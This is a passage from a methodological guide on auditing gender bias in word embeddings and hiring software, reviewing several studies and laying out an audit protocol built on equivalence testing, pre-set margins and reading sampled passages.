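A direct test needs a measure of how well the system serves each person. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, built a system that ranks job adverts for a candidate. They used 2,085 British adverts in 14 job classes and 200 short biographies for each class, and matched the mix of men and women in each class to the British workforce. They counted an advert as relevant if it belonged to the candidate's own profession.

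They scored each candidate's ten highest-ranked adverts with NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant items near the top. If only one advert is relevant, the list scores 1 when that advert comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. From these scores they calculated two kinds of gap:

- **The group gap** is the difference between the average score for men and the average score for women.
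- **The counterfactual gap** compares each candidate with a copy whose gender has been swapped. It is the average size of the change in score, whichever way the score moves.

For a ranking system built on BERT, the results were:

| version of the system | ranking quality | group gap | counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.812 | 0.117 | 0.027 |
| training data balanced by gender | 0.798 | 0.126 | 0.031 |
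| training penalty based on gendered wording in adverts | 0.744 | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| top ten reordered, most neutral adverts first | 0.870 | 0.065 | 0.025 |

Balancing the training data and adding the penalty each widened the group gap slightly. Reordering the top ten nearly halved the gap and improved the rankings. The researchers describe men and women as statistically indistinguishable after the reordering, but only because they set the threshold at p = 0.001. The p-value was 0.005, so the difference was still significant at the usual 5% level.

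Kumar and colleagues motivate their work by observing that aligning the distributions of men and women within a system's embeddings often leaves gaps in performance. They tested balancing, a training penalty and reordering, but no alignment method, so that claim depends on earlier research.

Swapping a candidate's gender changed the score by only 0.027 on average, so explicit gender words probably account for a small part of the 0.117 group gap. The rest could come from subtler cues in the biographies or from the mix of jobs, because men and women in the data have different professions and some professions may be easier to match. An auditor can check whether the mix of jobs matters by calculating the group gap within each profession.

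Neither gap shows whether the word vectors caused it. To find out, the auditor needs to build one version of the system with the original vectors and another with the edited ones, keep everything else the same, and compare the gaps. The auditor should train each version several times and resample people to get confidence intervals, just as one resamples documents to get intervals for counts.

### Cues that remain in a CV

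Hiring data often contain biased decisions as well as gendered language. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) studies both, using 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has a fair suitability score and a second score biased by gender. The researchers trained their systems on the biased scores, because real employers rarely have fair ones, and kept the fair scores for testing.

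They represented the biographies in the CVs with nine embedding models, from GloVe and fastText to two recent models from OpenAI. A classifier could identify a candidate's gender from the original text with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. Scrubbing removes names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. The classifier was still right for 74.5% to 80.2% of candidates after scrubbing, so the remaining words evidently differ between the men and women in the data.

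In the more important test, the researchers took the 100 best candidates according to the fair scores and counted how many of the men and how many of the women each system had also ranked in its top 100. For fastText with the original biographies, the published figures correspond to 48 of the 49 men but only 21 of the 51 women.

They also tried adversarial training, in which one part of the network learns to predict gender while the shared layers learn to make it fail. The table shows the range over the nine embedding models. The first column of figures is the number of people of the less common gender in the top 100 divided by the number of the other gender, so 1 means equal numbers.

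| text and training | gender balance in the top 100 | gap in share of deserving candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| original, ordinary training | 0.24–0.33 | 0.49–0.63 |
| original, adversarial training | 0.35–0.70 | 0.19–0.49 |
| scrubbed, ordinary training | 0.67–0.92 | 0.09–0.21 |
| scrubbed, adversarial training | 0.64–0.89 | 0.11–0.25 |

Scrubbing the text helped more than adversarial training did. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text reduced the gap for five of the embedding models and increased it for four.

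The amount of gender information left in the text did not predict the size of the gap. After scrubbing, gender was easiest to recover with the larger OpenAI model (80.2%), which had a gap of 0.15, and hardest with FastText (74.5%), which had a gap of 0.19. These gaps are too close to rank the models, because each is based on about 50 men and 50 women. A gap of 0.15 has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 either way. The fall from around 0.5 to around 0.15 is much larger than that margin and is unlikely to be chance.

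The CVs are synthetic, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys expect real ones to contain more varied and less predictable clues to gender. An employer could repeat the study with its own records, but would need a measure of suitability unaffected by past bias, which is the hardest part to get.

### Many pairs, few people

An audit can go wrong before it reaches the system's decisions. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) tested six sentence-embedding models of the kind recruitment sites use to match people with jobs, using 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between the men's biographies and the women's, and treated a higher value as a sign of less bias.

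An early version of the analysis compared two models by pooling all the male–female pairs, up to 290 million for the largest profession. The averages differed by only 0.0046, but the p-value was practically zero. The test wrongly treated the pairs as independent. A thousand men and a thousand women form a million pairs from only 2,000 biographies, so one unusual biography affects a thousand pairs.

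Yadav replaced this test with one that uses a single value for each of the 28 professions, the difference between the two models' scores. The new test checks whether these differences tend to go in the same direction. Yadav computed intervals for a single profession by resampling the biographies. The resampling is quick because the average cosine over all pairs of length-1 vectors equals the dot product of the two group averages, which avoids recalculating millions of pairs.

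With the corrected test, a version of the E5 model trained to imitate another model's outputs (distillation) scored 0.177 lower than the original E5, and all 28 professions moved in the same direction. A version trained to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents scored 0.012 lower, which was not significant (p = 0.22).

But the measure can mislead even when the p-value is correct. If training spreads all the biographies further apart, men's will be less similar to other men's as well as to women's. Comparing male–female similarity with similarity among people of the same gender would have been a useful control for this. When Yadav centred the vectors, by subtracting their overall average, and removed their main directions of variation, the difference for the distilled models was unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore relies partly on a second test, in which both distilled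 models preferred stereotyped sentences about professions. That test was one of 24, with no correction for multiple testing.

Yadav also acknowledges that the audit did not measure rankings. It therefore cannot show whether these models would place women below equally qualified men in a recruiter's search results. Testing this would require job adverts, candidates with known qualifications and each candidate's position in the results.

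### One gap closes and another stays open

A debiased system can pass a test that uses "he" and "she" but fail one that uses neither. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) studied coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. The standard WinoBias test uses sentences such as "The doctor hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed" and compares how well a system performs when the sentences fit a gender stereotype and when they go against one.

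SoWinoBias uses sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". Nothing in the sentence states anyone's gender, but both "nurse" and "beautiful" are stereotypically female. In the matching sentence, the nurse likes the doctor and "they" refers to the doctor. A system with no bias should be equally good at both. Dawkins built 4,096 sentences of each kind and trained the same coreference system with five sets of word vectors. The table shows how many points better each system did on the stereotyped sentences:

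| word vectors | "he" and "she" | "they" | "they", with gender-swapped training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| hard-debiased GloVe | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| gender-neutral GloVe | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

RAN pushes apart neutral words that are close because they share a gender association. The last column is for training data with added copies of the sentences in which words like "he" and "she" are swapped.

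Hard debiasing removed three-quarters of the gap with "he" and "she" but less than a fifth of the gap with "they". This is possible because, in the debiased vectors, the female-stereotyped adjectives no longer had any average association with words like "she" and "woman" but were still significantly closer to stereotypically female occupations than to male ones. Debiasing had reduced that association with occupations only from 0.064 to 0.047.

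Reducing the association further did not reliably help either. INLP lowered it to 0.017, and a linear classifier could barely recover gender from the INLP vectors, yet among the systems trained without swapped data, INLP had the largest gap on sentences with "they". Swapping genders in the training data helped most systems but nearly doubled the gap for hard debiasing, giving that combination the largest gap of all on these sentences.

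The system also read a second set of vectors, computed from the whole sentence, which Dawkins did not edit, so some of the gap may come from those. The adjectives are also all stereotypically female, so if a system tends to link "they" to words like "nurse" whatever the adjective, its results will appear to show a stereotype about beauty. An auditor can correct for this tendency by adding sentences with neutral adjectives, such as "because they were tired", and subtracting the gap on those.

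For hate-speech detection, the relevant gap also depends on whether the concern is wrongly flagging harmless posts by members of a group or missing hateful posts about them. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested for the first error on 83,077 tweets with information about their authors, and for the second on 44,671 posts with information about the people targeted. They trained the same classifier with skip-gram, fastText and GloVe vectors, before and after hard debiasing or a softer version of it.

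The effects went in both directions, and most were not significant. For missed hate speech, the clearest effect of debiasing was harmful. With the original skip-gram vectors, the classifier missed relatively fewer hateful posts about women than about men. Both kinds of debiasing raised the miss rate for women relative to men (p = 0.041 and 0.042). However, there were 18 comparisons of this type, so chance alone would produce about one such result.

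Sun and colleagues also tested whether bias scores for the vectors could predict these errors. Better scores were associated with smaller gaps in how often the classifier missed hate speech about some groups, such as Asian people, but they did not predict wrongly flagged authors. This pattern fits the distinction between words about a group and words by its members. It still needs confirmation, because three embeddings in three versions give only nine values of each score, no matter how many posts are classified.

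### When erasing a feature does improve a system

The best results for erasure come from work on a different problem. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares documents from different sources or in different languages, which embeddings often place far apart even when they are about the same thing.

Suppose the first number in a vector represents a document's subject and the second its language. A German summary of a court case is at (0.6, 0.8), a French summary of the same case is at (0.6, −0.8), and a German summary of an unrelated case is at (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the first German summary with the French one is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. With the other German summary it is −0.36 + 0.64, or 0.28, so a search for the same case would return the wrong document. Without the second number, the dot products are 0.36 and −0.36, and the search would return the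 right one.

Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about a document's source or language from the embeddings of ten models. On summaries of Swiss court decisions, one model's first result was the matching summary in the other language for 17.8% of German and French documents before erasure and 74.8% after. Erasure also made clusters of American congressional bills and newspaper articles match the documents' topics better with every model. Tests on other legal and news collections showed no loss of quality.

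This evidence comes from the system's actual task, and it shows that removing a linear feature can improve results a lot, probably because language and source dominate these vectors. Retrieval tended to improve more when a single direction held more of the total variation before erasure (a correlation of 0.79). Gender accounts for much less of the variation in word vectors, so removing its direction leaves most similarities almost unchanged.

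The method also has limits that matter for an audit. It can remove only labeled features, so any difference between documents that nobody recorded stays. When a feature is related to the subject matter, removing it can distort the subject matter. Removing the source did not help with a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which removing language with LEACE gave mixed results.

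### Co-occurrence in the text that language models learn from

Newer language models have no single vector for "nurse", but counts from their training text may still be informative. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Stereotyped preferences appeared early, at about the time the models were learning to predict ordinary text, and changed little afterwards.

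To compare these preferences with the training text, they used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated a difference in PMI, in this example the PMI of "Italy" with "lazy" minus its PMI with "diligent". They counted words as occurring together if they were up to 40 words apart. They used two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and a large sample of each model's training text. They then checked whether the models favoured the stereotyped sentence more when this difference was larger.

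Some of the correlation could have arisen for uninteresting reasons. Language models tend to prefer common words, and PMI also depends on how common words are. The researchers therefore controlled for four quantities:

- how often the words shared by the two sentences occur;
- the difference in frequency between the words that distinguish the sentences;
- the sum of those words' frequencies;
- the difference in length between the sentences.

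They replaced every quantity with its rank and predicted both the PMI difference and the model's preference from the four controls. Then they correlated the parts of each that the controls did not explain. The correlation was not positive before training, but it was positive and significant from the 2,000th training step onwards for both models and both sets of sentences.

So when the text favours the stereotype in a pair, the model tends to favour it too, and word frequency and sentence length do not fully explain this correlation. The correlation is useful for deciding which associations to test in a language model. It does not show that the co-occurrences cause the model's preferences, because other features of the text could affect both. For example, if informal writing mentions Italy often and uses "lazy" more than "diligent", the PMI difference will rise. The model might then prefer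 "lazy" because the sentence sounds informal, without having learned anything about Italians.

Experiments that change the training text come closer to testing cause. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained with the same settings on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of sentences, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. A model trained on one blend of two corpora scored 63.5%, higher than models trained on either corpus alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Part of this difference may be chance, since scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.8 points among smaller models that differed only in their random starting values.

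Even if removing Reddit from the training data had a clear effect, that would not show that co-occurrence was the cause, because Reddit also differs from other text in style, subject and much else. A stronger test would change only the relevant co-occurrence counts, for instance by swapping "lazy" and "diligent" in sentences about Italy, and then retrain the model. It would also have to measure the model's decisions in use, such as how it rates an Italian job applicant, because a preference for one sentence over another is not a decision of that kind.

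### Whether skewed wording changes what people do

Everything so far concerns software, but a skewed word could also affect readers directly. Job adverts are a good test, because many employers now replace words such as "competitive", hoping to attract more women. In some psychological experiments, women found adverts with many masculine words less appealing.

Hu, Denier and colleagues, in *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender*, analysed 28.6 million British adverts from 2018 to 2023. They used word embeddings to score several aspects of the wording from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with the share of women in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The estimated effects of a one-point increase were:

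| type of wording | change in women's share, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| feminine nouns and pronouns | −0.074 | −0.142 to −0.006 |
| feminine personal qualities, such as "caring" | −0.260 | −0.505 to −0.016 |
| feminine work roles, such as those that need social skills | −0.096 | −0.186 to −0.006 |
| family-friendly conditions, such as parental leave | +0.313 | +0.037 to +0.589 |
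| inclusive workplace culture | +0.072 | +0.005 to +0.138 |

On these estimates, more feminine wording slightly reduces the share of women, while mentioning family-friendly conditions raises it. Wording about equality and diversity had no detectable effect on the share of workers from racial minorities.

The causal interpretation depends on a questionable assumption. To separate the effect of wording on the workforce from the reverse effect, Hu and colleagues used the length of each advert as an instrument. This requires length to be related to the share of women only through wording. But longer adverts may come from larger employers or be for more senior jobs, and employer size and seniority could each affect the share of women in other ways. The researchers also used length as the instrument for every type of wording, one at a time. The p-values in the table all lie between 0.026 and 0.037,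 as we would expect if the five results were the same association with length on different scales.

The evidence for the reverse effect has narrower intervals. Where women's share of the workforce was one percentage point higher, the score for feminine personal qualities was 0.28 points higher (0.16 to 0.40). That estimate uses workforce figures from 2001 and 2002, well before the adverts were written. Skewed wording may therefore partly result from who already does a job.

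Random assignment avoids the problem with instruments. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) combined a large observational study with an experiment. The observational study covered 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 American job postings over two years, according to ERE (2023), a recruitment news site. The experiment had 2,500 job seekers. Each saw the same job with feminine, masculine or neutral wording, and with a recruiter who was female, male or of unstated gender (WIA Report, *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little*, 2023).

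Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a significant effect on whether women applied. Castilla and Rho conclude that any influence on job seekers of either gender is too small to matter in practice.

The experiment alone could have missed a moderate effect. If half the participants were women and the groups were equal in size, about 417 women saw each wording. With roughly half applying, a difference of up to seven percentage points would fall within the margin of error. The observational study is much larger but lacks random assignment. Together, the two studies make a large effect on applications unlikely, and nothing in Hu and colleagues' estimates suggests that more feminine wording would attract women.

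Wording that applicants ignore can still affect software that processes it. In the job-ranking study by Kumar and colleagues, moving adverts with less gendered wording up the list nearly halved the gap between men and women. An employer that finds skewed words in its adverts therefore has two effects to measure. It can randomly assign the old and new wording to its vacancies and compare who applies, and it can run both versions through its ranking system and compare who sees them.

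## Running the combined audit and reporting it

An audit of an employer with skewed job adverts and software that reads them covers word vectors, text and decisions, and each may lead to a different verdict. An auditor who decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results can nearly always find a combination that looks good. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose a protocol for auditing insurance prices that requires the auditor to fix every design choice before examining the data. Later decisions about which tests to run or which margins to apply, they argue, undermine the error rates the auditor reports, and the same applies to an audit of words.

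### The order of work

1. Write down the claim to test, the files it covers and the system that uses them. Without a written claim, a team that finds a zero projection and a skewed count can publish whichever it prefers, since both are correct.
2. Choose the words before seeing any results, by a rule that fits the use, such as every job title in last year's adverts. Mark the words that ought to be gendered. If the choice comes later, awkward words tend to drop off the list.
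3. Fix the seed words, the tolerance for the vectors, the margin for the counts and the method for calculating intervals. Choosing the seed words afterwards can mean choosing the result, as the case of "surgeon" showed. They should also be about equally common, given the distortion that Valentini and colleagues found.
4. Measure the original vectors as well as the debiased ones. With the debiased file alone, nobody can tell whether the edit created a zero or the word was near zero already.
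5. Count usage in each source separately. A pooled count can hide opposite skews, as it did for "model".
6. Compare the two measures word by word. Opposite leans cancel in an ordinary average, and an average of absolute values has the reverse problem, because chance differences can no longer cancel. If 200 words are all neutral and each log ratio has a standard error of 0.12, the average absolute log ratio will still be about 0.10, which looks like a 10% skew. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, describe the same inflation in gaps between groups' error rates.
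7. Examine the disagreements, beginning with the shuffled-text and seed checks. Valentini and colleagues found that word frequency alone can produce a lean, and an auditor who skips these checks may spend days reading passages to explain an artefact. A recovery test belongs here too.
8. Test the system. The speech-translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) did not closely follow the gender pattern of each term in their training data, so counts are no substitute for looking at outputs.
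9. Report every word, including the failures and the undecided ones, and keep the files. Huang and Hooker recommend storing the data with a hashed manifest, a list of digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change.

An unexpected result may raise a new question halfway through. The auditor can pursue it, but should label the answer as exploratory.

### Four possible outcomes

Once both measures are in, each word with enough data falls into one row of this table:

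| vector | usage | likely explanation | next check | statement it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | the text uses the word evenly, and the vector has no lean along the chosen direction | other word pairs; each source separately | "Neutral on both stated measures, in this file and this text." |
| neutral | skewed | the edit removed the lean; if the original vector was also near zero, narrow word pairs, training or cancelling associations | the original vector, then a sample of passages | "Neutral along this direction in the edited file. The text uses the word more often near one group." |
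| leaning | neutral | word frequency, seed words or shared neighbours | shuffled text, other seeds, context words | "Used evenly in this text. The vector leans towards one group." |
| leaning | skewed | the word was missing from the list to neutralise, or is gendered by definition | the list and the rule behind it | "Leans in both the vector and the text." |

If the two leans in the last row point in opposite directions, as they did for "evil" in the film subtitles, the auditor should investigate the word as they would one in the third row.

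None of the four statements mentions the system's decisions, which need their own test.

### Why a non-significant difference is not neutrality

The auditor needs evidence that a word's ratio is close to 1 before putting it in a "neutral" usage row. A non-significant test result doesn't provide this, because it may mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, 2026). Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect.

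Equivalence testing presumes that a word is skewed until the data show otherwise. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest skew that is too small to matter. With a margin of 1.25, a word's rate near female words may be between 0.80 (1/1.25) and 1.25 times its rate near male words, or between −0.223 and 0.223 on the log scale. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true ratio is 1.25 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is 0.80 or less. The word counts as neutral only if the tests reject both hypotheses.

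A confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25. (The figure is 90% because each test leaves 5% on one side.)

These invented words show how this differs from an ordinary test. In this example, the text has as many tokens near female words as near male words, and occurrences are independent. A real audit would get its intervals by resampling documents.

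| word | near female words | near male words | ratio | 90% interval | significantly different from 1? | verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| editor | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 | no | neutral |
| teacher | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.08–1.13 | yes | neutral |
| glazier | 22 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.66–1.83 | no | inconclusive |
| librarian | 140 | 100 | 1.40 | 1.13–1.74 | yes | inconclusive |
| receptionist | 300 | 150 | 2.00 | 1.70–2.36 | yes | skewed |

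An ordinary test would flag "teacher" but not "editor" or "glazier". Yet the skew of "teacher" is real but small, while "glazier" could be 1.8 times as common near female words. Size also mattered in Huang and Hooker's audit of 34 Illinois car insurers. Their test of whether a rating factor was standing in for race gave a statistically significant result for all 34 companies, but the shift exceeded their threshold for only 16.

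### Choosing the margin and the interval

The margin of 1.25 has precedents. American employment practice often treats a selection rate below 0.80 of another group's as a warning sign, and Huang and Hooker turn that ratio into the same limits of ±0.223. Drug regulators accept two versions of a medicine as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 and 1.25. Neither precedent concerns words, so an auditor still has to justify the figure. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. For a ranking system, that could be the smallest skew in the training text that produces a noticeable gap in its rankings, if that has been measured.

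Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the limits in advance. Otherwise, an auditor could see the results in the table and choose a margin of 2, which would let "librarian" pass. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the auditor also specifies a harmful direction. That makes sense for a gap in hiring scores, where the concern may be a disadvantage to one group. For word usage, a skew in either direction contradicts a claim of neutrality, so the audit needs both an upper and a lower limit.

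The method for calculating the interval also affects the verdict. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap between two groups, and calculated intervals in two standard ways from the same resampled data. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resampled results. The basic method reflects those limits around the original estimate, so its intervals are the same width. With a margin of half a percentage point, the percentile method gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones. The basic method gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, and left fewer audits undecided. However, the basic method's intervals contained the true value only 84.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the percentile method.

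Those results concern differences between absolute gaps, which are harder to estimate than a log ratio, so the percentile method may not always be safer. But they show that a method can settle more cases by making more mistakes. An auditor can check for this by simulating text with known ratios and counting how often each method is wrong.

### Two hundred words that pass the vector test

Suppose a company debiases its vectors and audits 200 words that its staff listed as neutral. The tolerance is an absolute cosine of 0.01 with the gender direction, and all 200 words pass. The auditor then counts them in the training text, with a margin of 1.25:

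| 90% interval for the usage ratio | words | verdict on usage |
|---|---|---|
| entirely between 0.80 and 1.25 | 94 | neutral |
| entirely outside that range | 46 | skewed |
| crosses 0.80, 1.25 or both | 60 | inconclusive |

Using the vector test alone, the company could have announced 200 neutral words, but only 94 of them (47%) are neutral on both measures. If 50 of the 60 inconclusive words had ratios not significantly different from 1, an auditor relying on an ordinary significance test would probably have called those 50 neutral too.

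A few of the 94 may have passed by chance. Among words whose true ratio lies at or beyond a limit, up to 5% will pass, so if 100 of the 200 words were really skewed that far, as many as five could have passed. A team that needs more assurance can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values from the equivalence tests.

The 60 inconclusive words need more text. Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning the size of an audit from a pilot sample, which for a usage ratio becomes

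text needed = current text × (2.49 × SE / d)²

SE is the current standard error of the log ratio, and d is the distance on the log scale between the ratio the auditor expects and the nearer limit. The factor 2.49 gives an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. "Glazier" has a standard error of 0.309. If its true ratio is 1.10, d is 0.128, and the auditor needs about 36 times as much text.

That much text may not exist. Text from a different kind of source would supply more occurrences but would answer a different question. The auditor should also decide in advance how much text to add, because someone who keeps adding documents until a word passes will eventually pass words that are skewed. The auditor should report a word that stays undecided as inconclusive, which Huang and Hooker stress is not a pass.

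For the 46 skewed words, the auditor checks the original vectors. Suppose 38 of them leaned the same way before debiasing. Then debiasing created their zeros. The other eight were already within the tolerance, so the auditor has to look for other causes, such as narrow word pairs or associations that cancel out.

### Reading a sample of passages

For each of the 46 words, the auditor randomly draws 50 passages where the word appears near female words and 50 where it appears near male words, with no more than one from any document. That makes 4,600 passages. If two readers each spend a minute on every passage, they will need about 150 hours in total, so a small team may have to start with the words that matter most to the system.

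Each passage should include the sentences before and after. The readers work separately, in random order and without knowing the word's ratio, and answer three questions:

- Does the word describe the woman or man mentioned nearby, or someone else?
- Which sense of the word is it?
- Does the passage report something about a particular person, generalise about women or men, or insult someone?

The readers' first answer can change the result. Suppose "consultant" occurs 400 times near female words and 250 times near male words, a ratio of 1.6, in hospital text with as many tokens near female words as near male words. The readers find that 20 of the 50 female passages describe a woman who is a consultant, and that most of the rest are about patients. Of the 50 male passages, 40 describe a male consultant. Applying these shares to the full counts gives estimates of 160 and 200, and the ratio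 falls to 0.8. Because each share comes from only 50 passages, the 90% interval is wide, from about 0.57 to 1.12. "Consultant" does occur more often near female words, but the auditor can't yet say whether the text describes more female or more male consultants than its baseline would suggest.

Some judgements need knowledge that an engineer may lack. In *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science*, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2023) ran workshops with experts in discrimination, who gave high priority to studying where the data came from. The experts also pointed out words that a single score handles badly, such as the Spanish "rico", which can mean "rich" or "tasty" or be part of "Puerto Rico".

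Readers will disagree, particularly about stereotypes, and the audit file should keep both sets of answers. Suppose two readers judge 100 passages. Both find a stereotype in 12 passages, neither does in 70, only the first does in 10, and only the second does in 8. They agree on 82 passages, but they would agree on about 67 if they marked stereotypes at random at the same rates. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.46. The auditor should report that both readers found a stereotype in 12% of the passages and at least one did in 30%.

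Readers can settle slips, such as a misread pronoun, through discussion, but it shouldn't erase real differences of opinion. If a reader from the group in question recognises an insult that the others don't, a majority vote would lose the most useful answer. The auditor should record each reader's reason and, with their consent, any relevant background.

### Words whose skew is accurate or appropriate

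"Pregnant" will occur far more often near female words in almost any text, and it should. Its presence among the 46 is a fault in the neutral list, not in the corpus, and debiasing has removed a link that the vectors should keep. The fix is to take the word off the list and repeat the debiasing from the original vectors. Some trans men and nonbinary people also become pregnant, so a system still shouldn't treat the word as proof that someone is a woman.

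The auditor marks such words before the results are in, because afterward it would be tempting to explain away every awkward word in the same way. If one turns up later, it stays in the total of 46, with a note giving the reason and the name of the person who decided.

Occupations are harder to judge. Suppose women make up 80% of nurses in a country, the text mentions women and men equally often, and "nurse" describes women at four times the rate it describes men. The skew then matches the workforce. It may be harmless in a program that sorts news articles by subject, but the match doesn't justify the skew in a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, because the present share of women doesn't show who would do the job well. The audit file therefore needs one column for whether a skew is accurate and another for whether it is appropriate for the intended use.

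Suppose the reading sorts the 46 words as follows:

| finding | words |
|---|---|
| skew follows from the meaning, as with "pregnant" | 5 |
| most passages near one group describe someone else | 9 |
| mostly factual descriptions of people | 24 |
| many generalisations or insults | 8 |

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest technical remedy is to repeat the debiasing with a wider set of word pairs. It suits words that are neutral towards "he" and "she" but lean towards one gender when the auditor measures them with names or job titles. It won't remove all the gender information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts the argument that embeddings spread this information over hundreds of directions. Repeating the debiasing also won't change any of the 46 usage ratios.

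To change usage, the team has to change the text and retrain. Bartl and Leavy, in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, tried this in 2024 with about 250 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia. A program replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they", and 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that "fireman" became "firefighter". They trained word2vec on the original and on the rewritten text, and also hard-debiased the original vectors. The first five rows of the table give the WEAT statistic, the raw difference in association before WEAT divides it by the spread:

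| test | original | rewritten text | hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| men's and women's names, careers and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 |
| maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 |
| science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| stereotypically male and female professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 |
| clusters that match gender | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| classifier accuracy for gender | 98% | 96% | 100% |

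Rewriting lowered all five statistics by 5% to 22%, while hard debiasing brought four of them to about zero. Bartl and Leavy see an advantage for rewriting in the last two rows, but two percentage points is a small improvement. (Their text gives 98% rather than 100% for the classifier after hard debiasing.) Scores on word-similarity tests changed by at most 0.01.

The effect sizes are less favourable: after rewriting, they rose from 1.37 to 1.51 for maths and arts and from 0.86 to 1.04 for science and arts. An auditor who had not chosen between the two versions of WEAT beforehand could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

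The rewriting also removes "he" and "she", so an auditor can no longer measure a he–she direction or count how often words appear near those pronouns. But it leaves names in place. In Bartl and Leavy's example sentence, Zachary becomes a "firefighter" but keeps his name, which may be why the association between names and careers fell by only a sixth. A team that uses this remedy should plan to check it with names and the remaining gendered nouns.

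To rebalance the text while keeping its pronouns, the team can add copies of sentences with the genders swapped, or remove the documents that contribute most to the skew. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) introduced a way to find those documents by estimating how removing each one would change the embedding's bias score, without retraining each time. But if those documents are the main source of information about nursing, removing them will make the vector for "nurse" worse.

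Sometimes no neutral wording exists. Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, note that an employer may want someone "considerate", a word readers tend to associate with women. Their method keeps such words and recommends how many masculine-coded ones to use alongside them. It scores each advert by combining a word count with a cosine measure, then searches for a mix of words that brings the score to zero with few changes. The method assumes that a masculine word cancels a feminine one, which is doubtful because a reader or a ranking system may respond to each separately. Castilla and Rho also found that gendered wording hardly affects who applies, which is another reason not to expect much from this method on its own.

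If the concern is the system's decisions, the most direct remedy is to change the system, and lists of gendered words may be a poor guide to what needs changing. In *Identifying Words in Job Advertisements Responsible for Gender Bias*, Kumar, Grosz and colleagues looked for the words in job adverts that made a BERT-based system score a candidate differently after they swapped the gender words in the candidate's biography. They compared these words with a list of gendered words from social psychologists. In adverts for software engineers, the method flagged an average of 6.0 words per advert and the experts' list flagged 4.5, with only 0.2 in common. In a 300-word advert, about 0.1 words would overlap by chance. The method mostly flagged words like "software", "engineer" and "team".

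Some of this may only reflect which words the system relies on for every match, and the method also flagged digits and punctuation fragments. But the finding suggests that rewriting "ambitious" and "supportive" might not change such a system's gender gap. Removing gender cues from CVs or reordering the results reduced gaps in the experiments on hiring systems, and both act directly on the decisions.

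The remaining option is to narrow the claim, which takes little effort and can be done immediately. This is enough if the only fault was an overstated claim, but it does not help an applicant whom the system ranks too low.

A company will often need several remedies. In the example, it removes the five words like "pregnant" from the neutral list and reads more uses of the nine words with misleading counts. For the 24 factual words, it tests its ranking system and changes it if there is a gap. Editing the text is best suited to the eight words with many generalisations or insults. Until that work is finished, the company should claim neutrality on both measures for only 94 words.

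### Tools for the work

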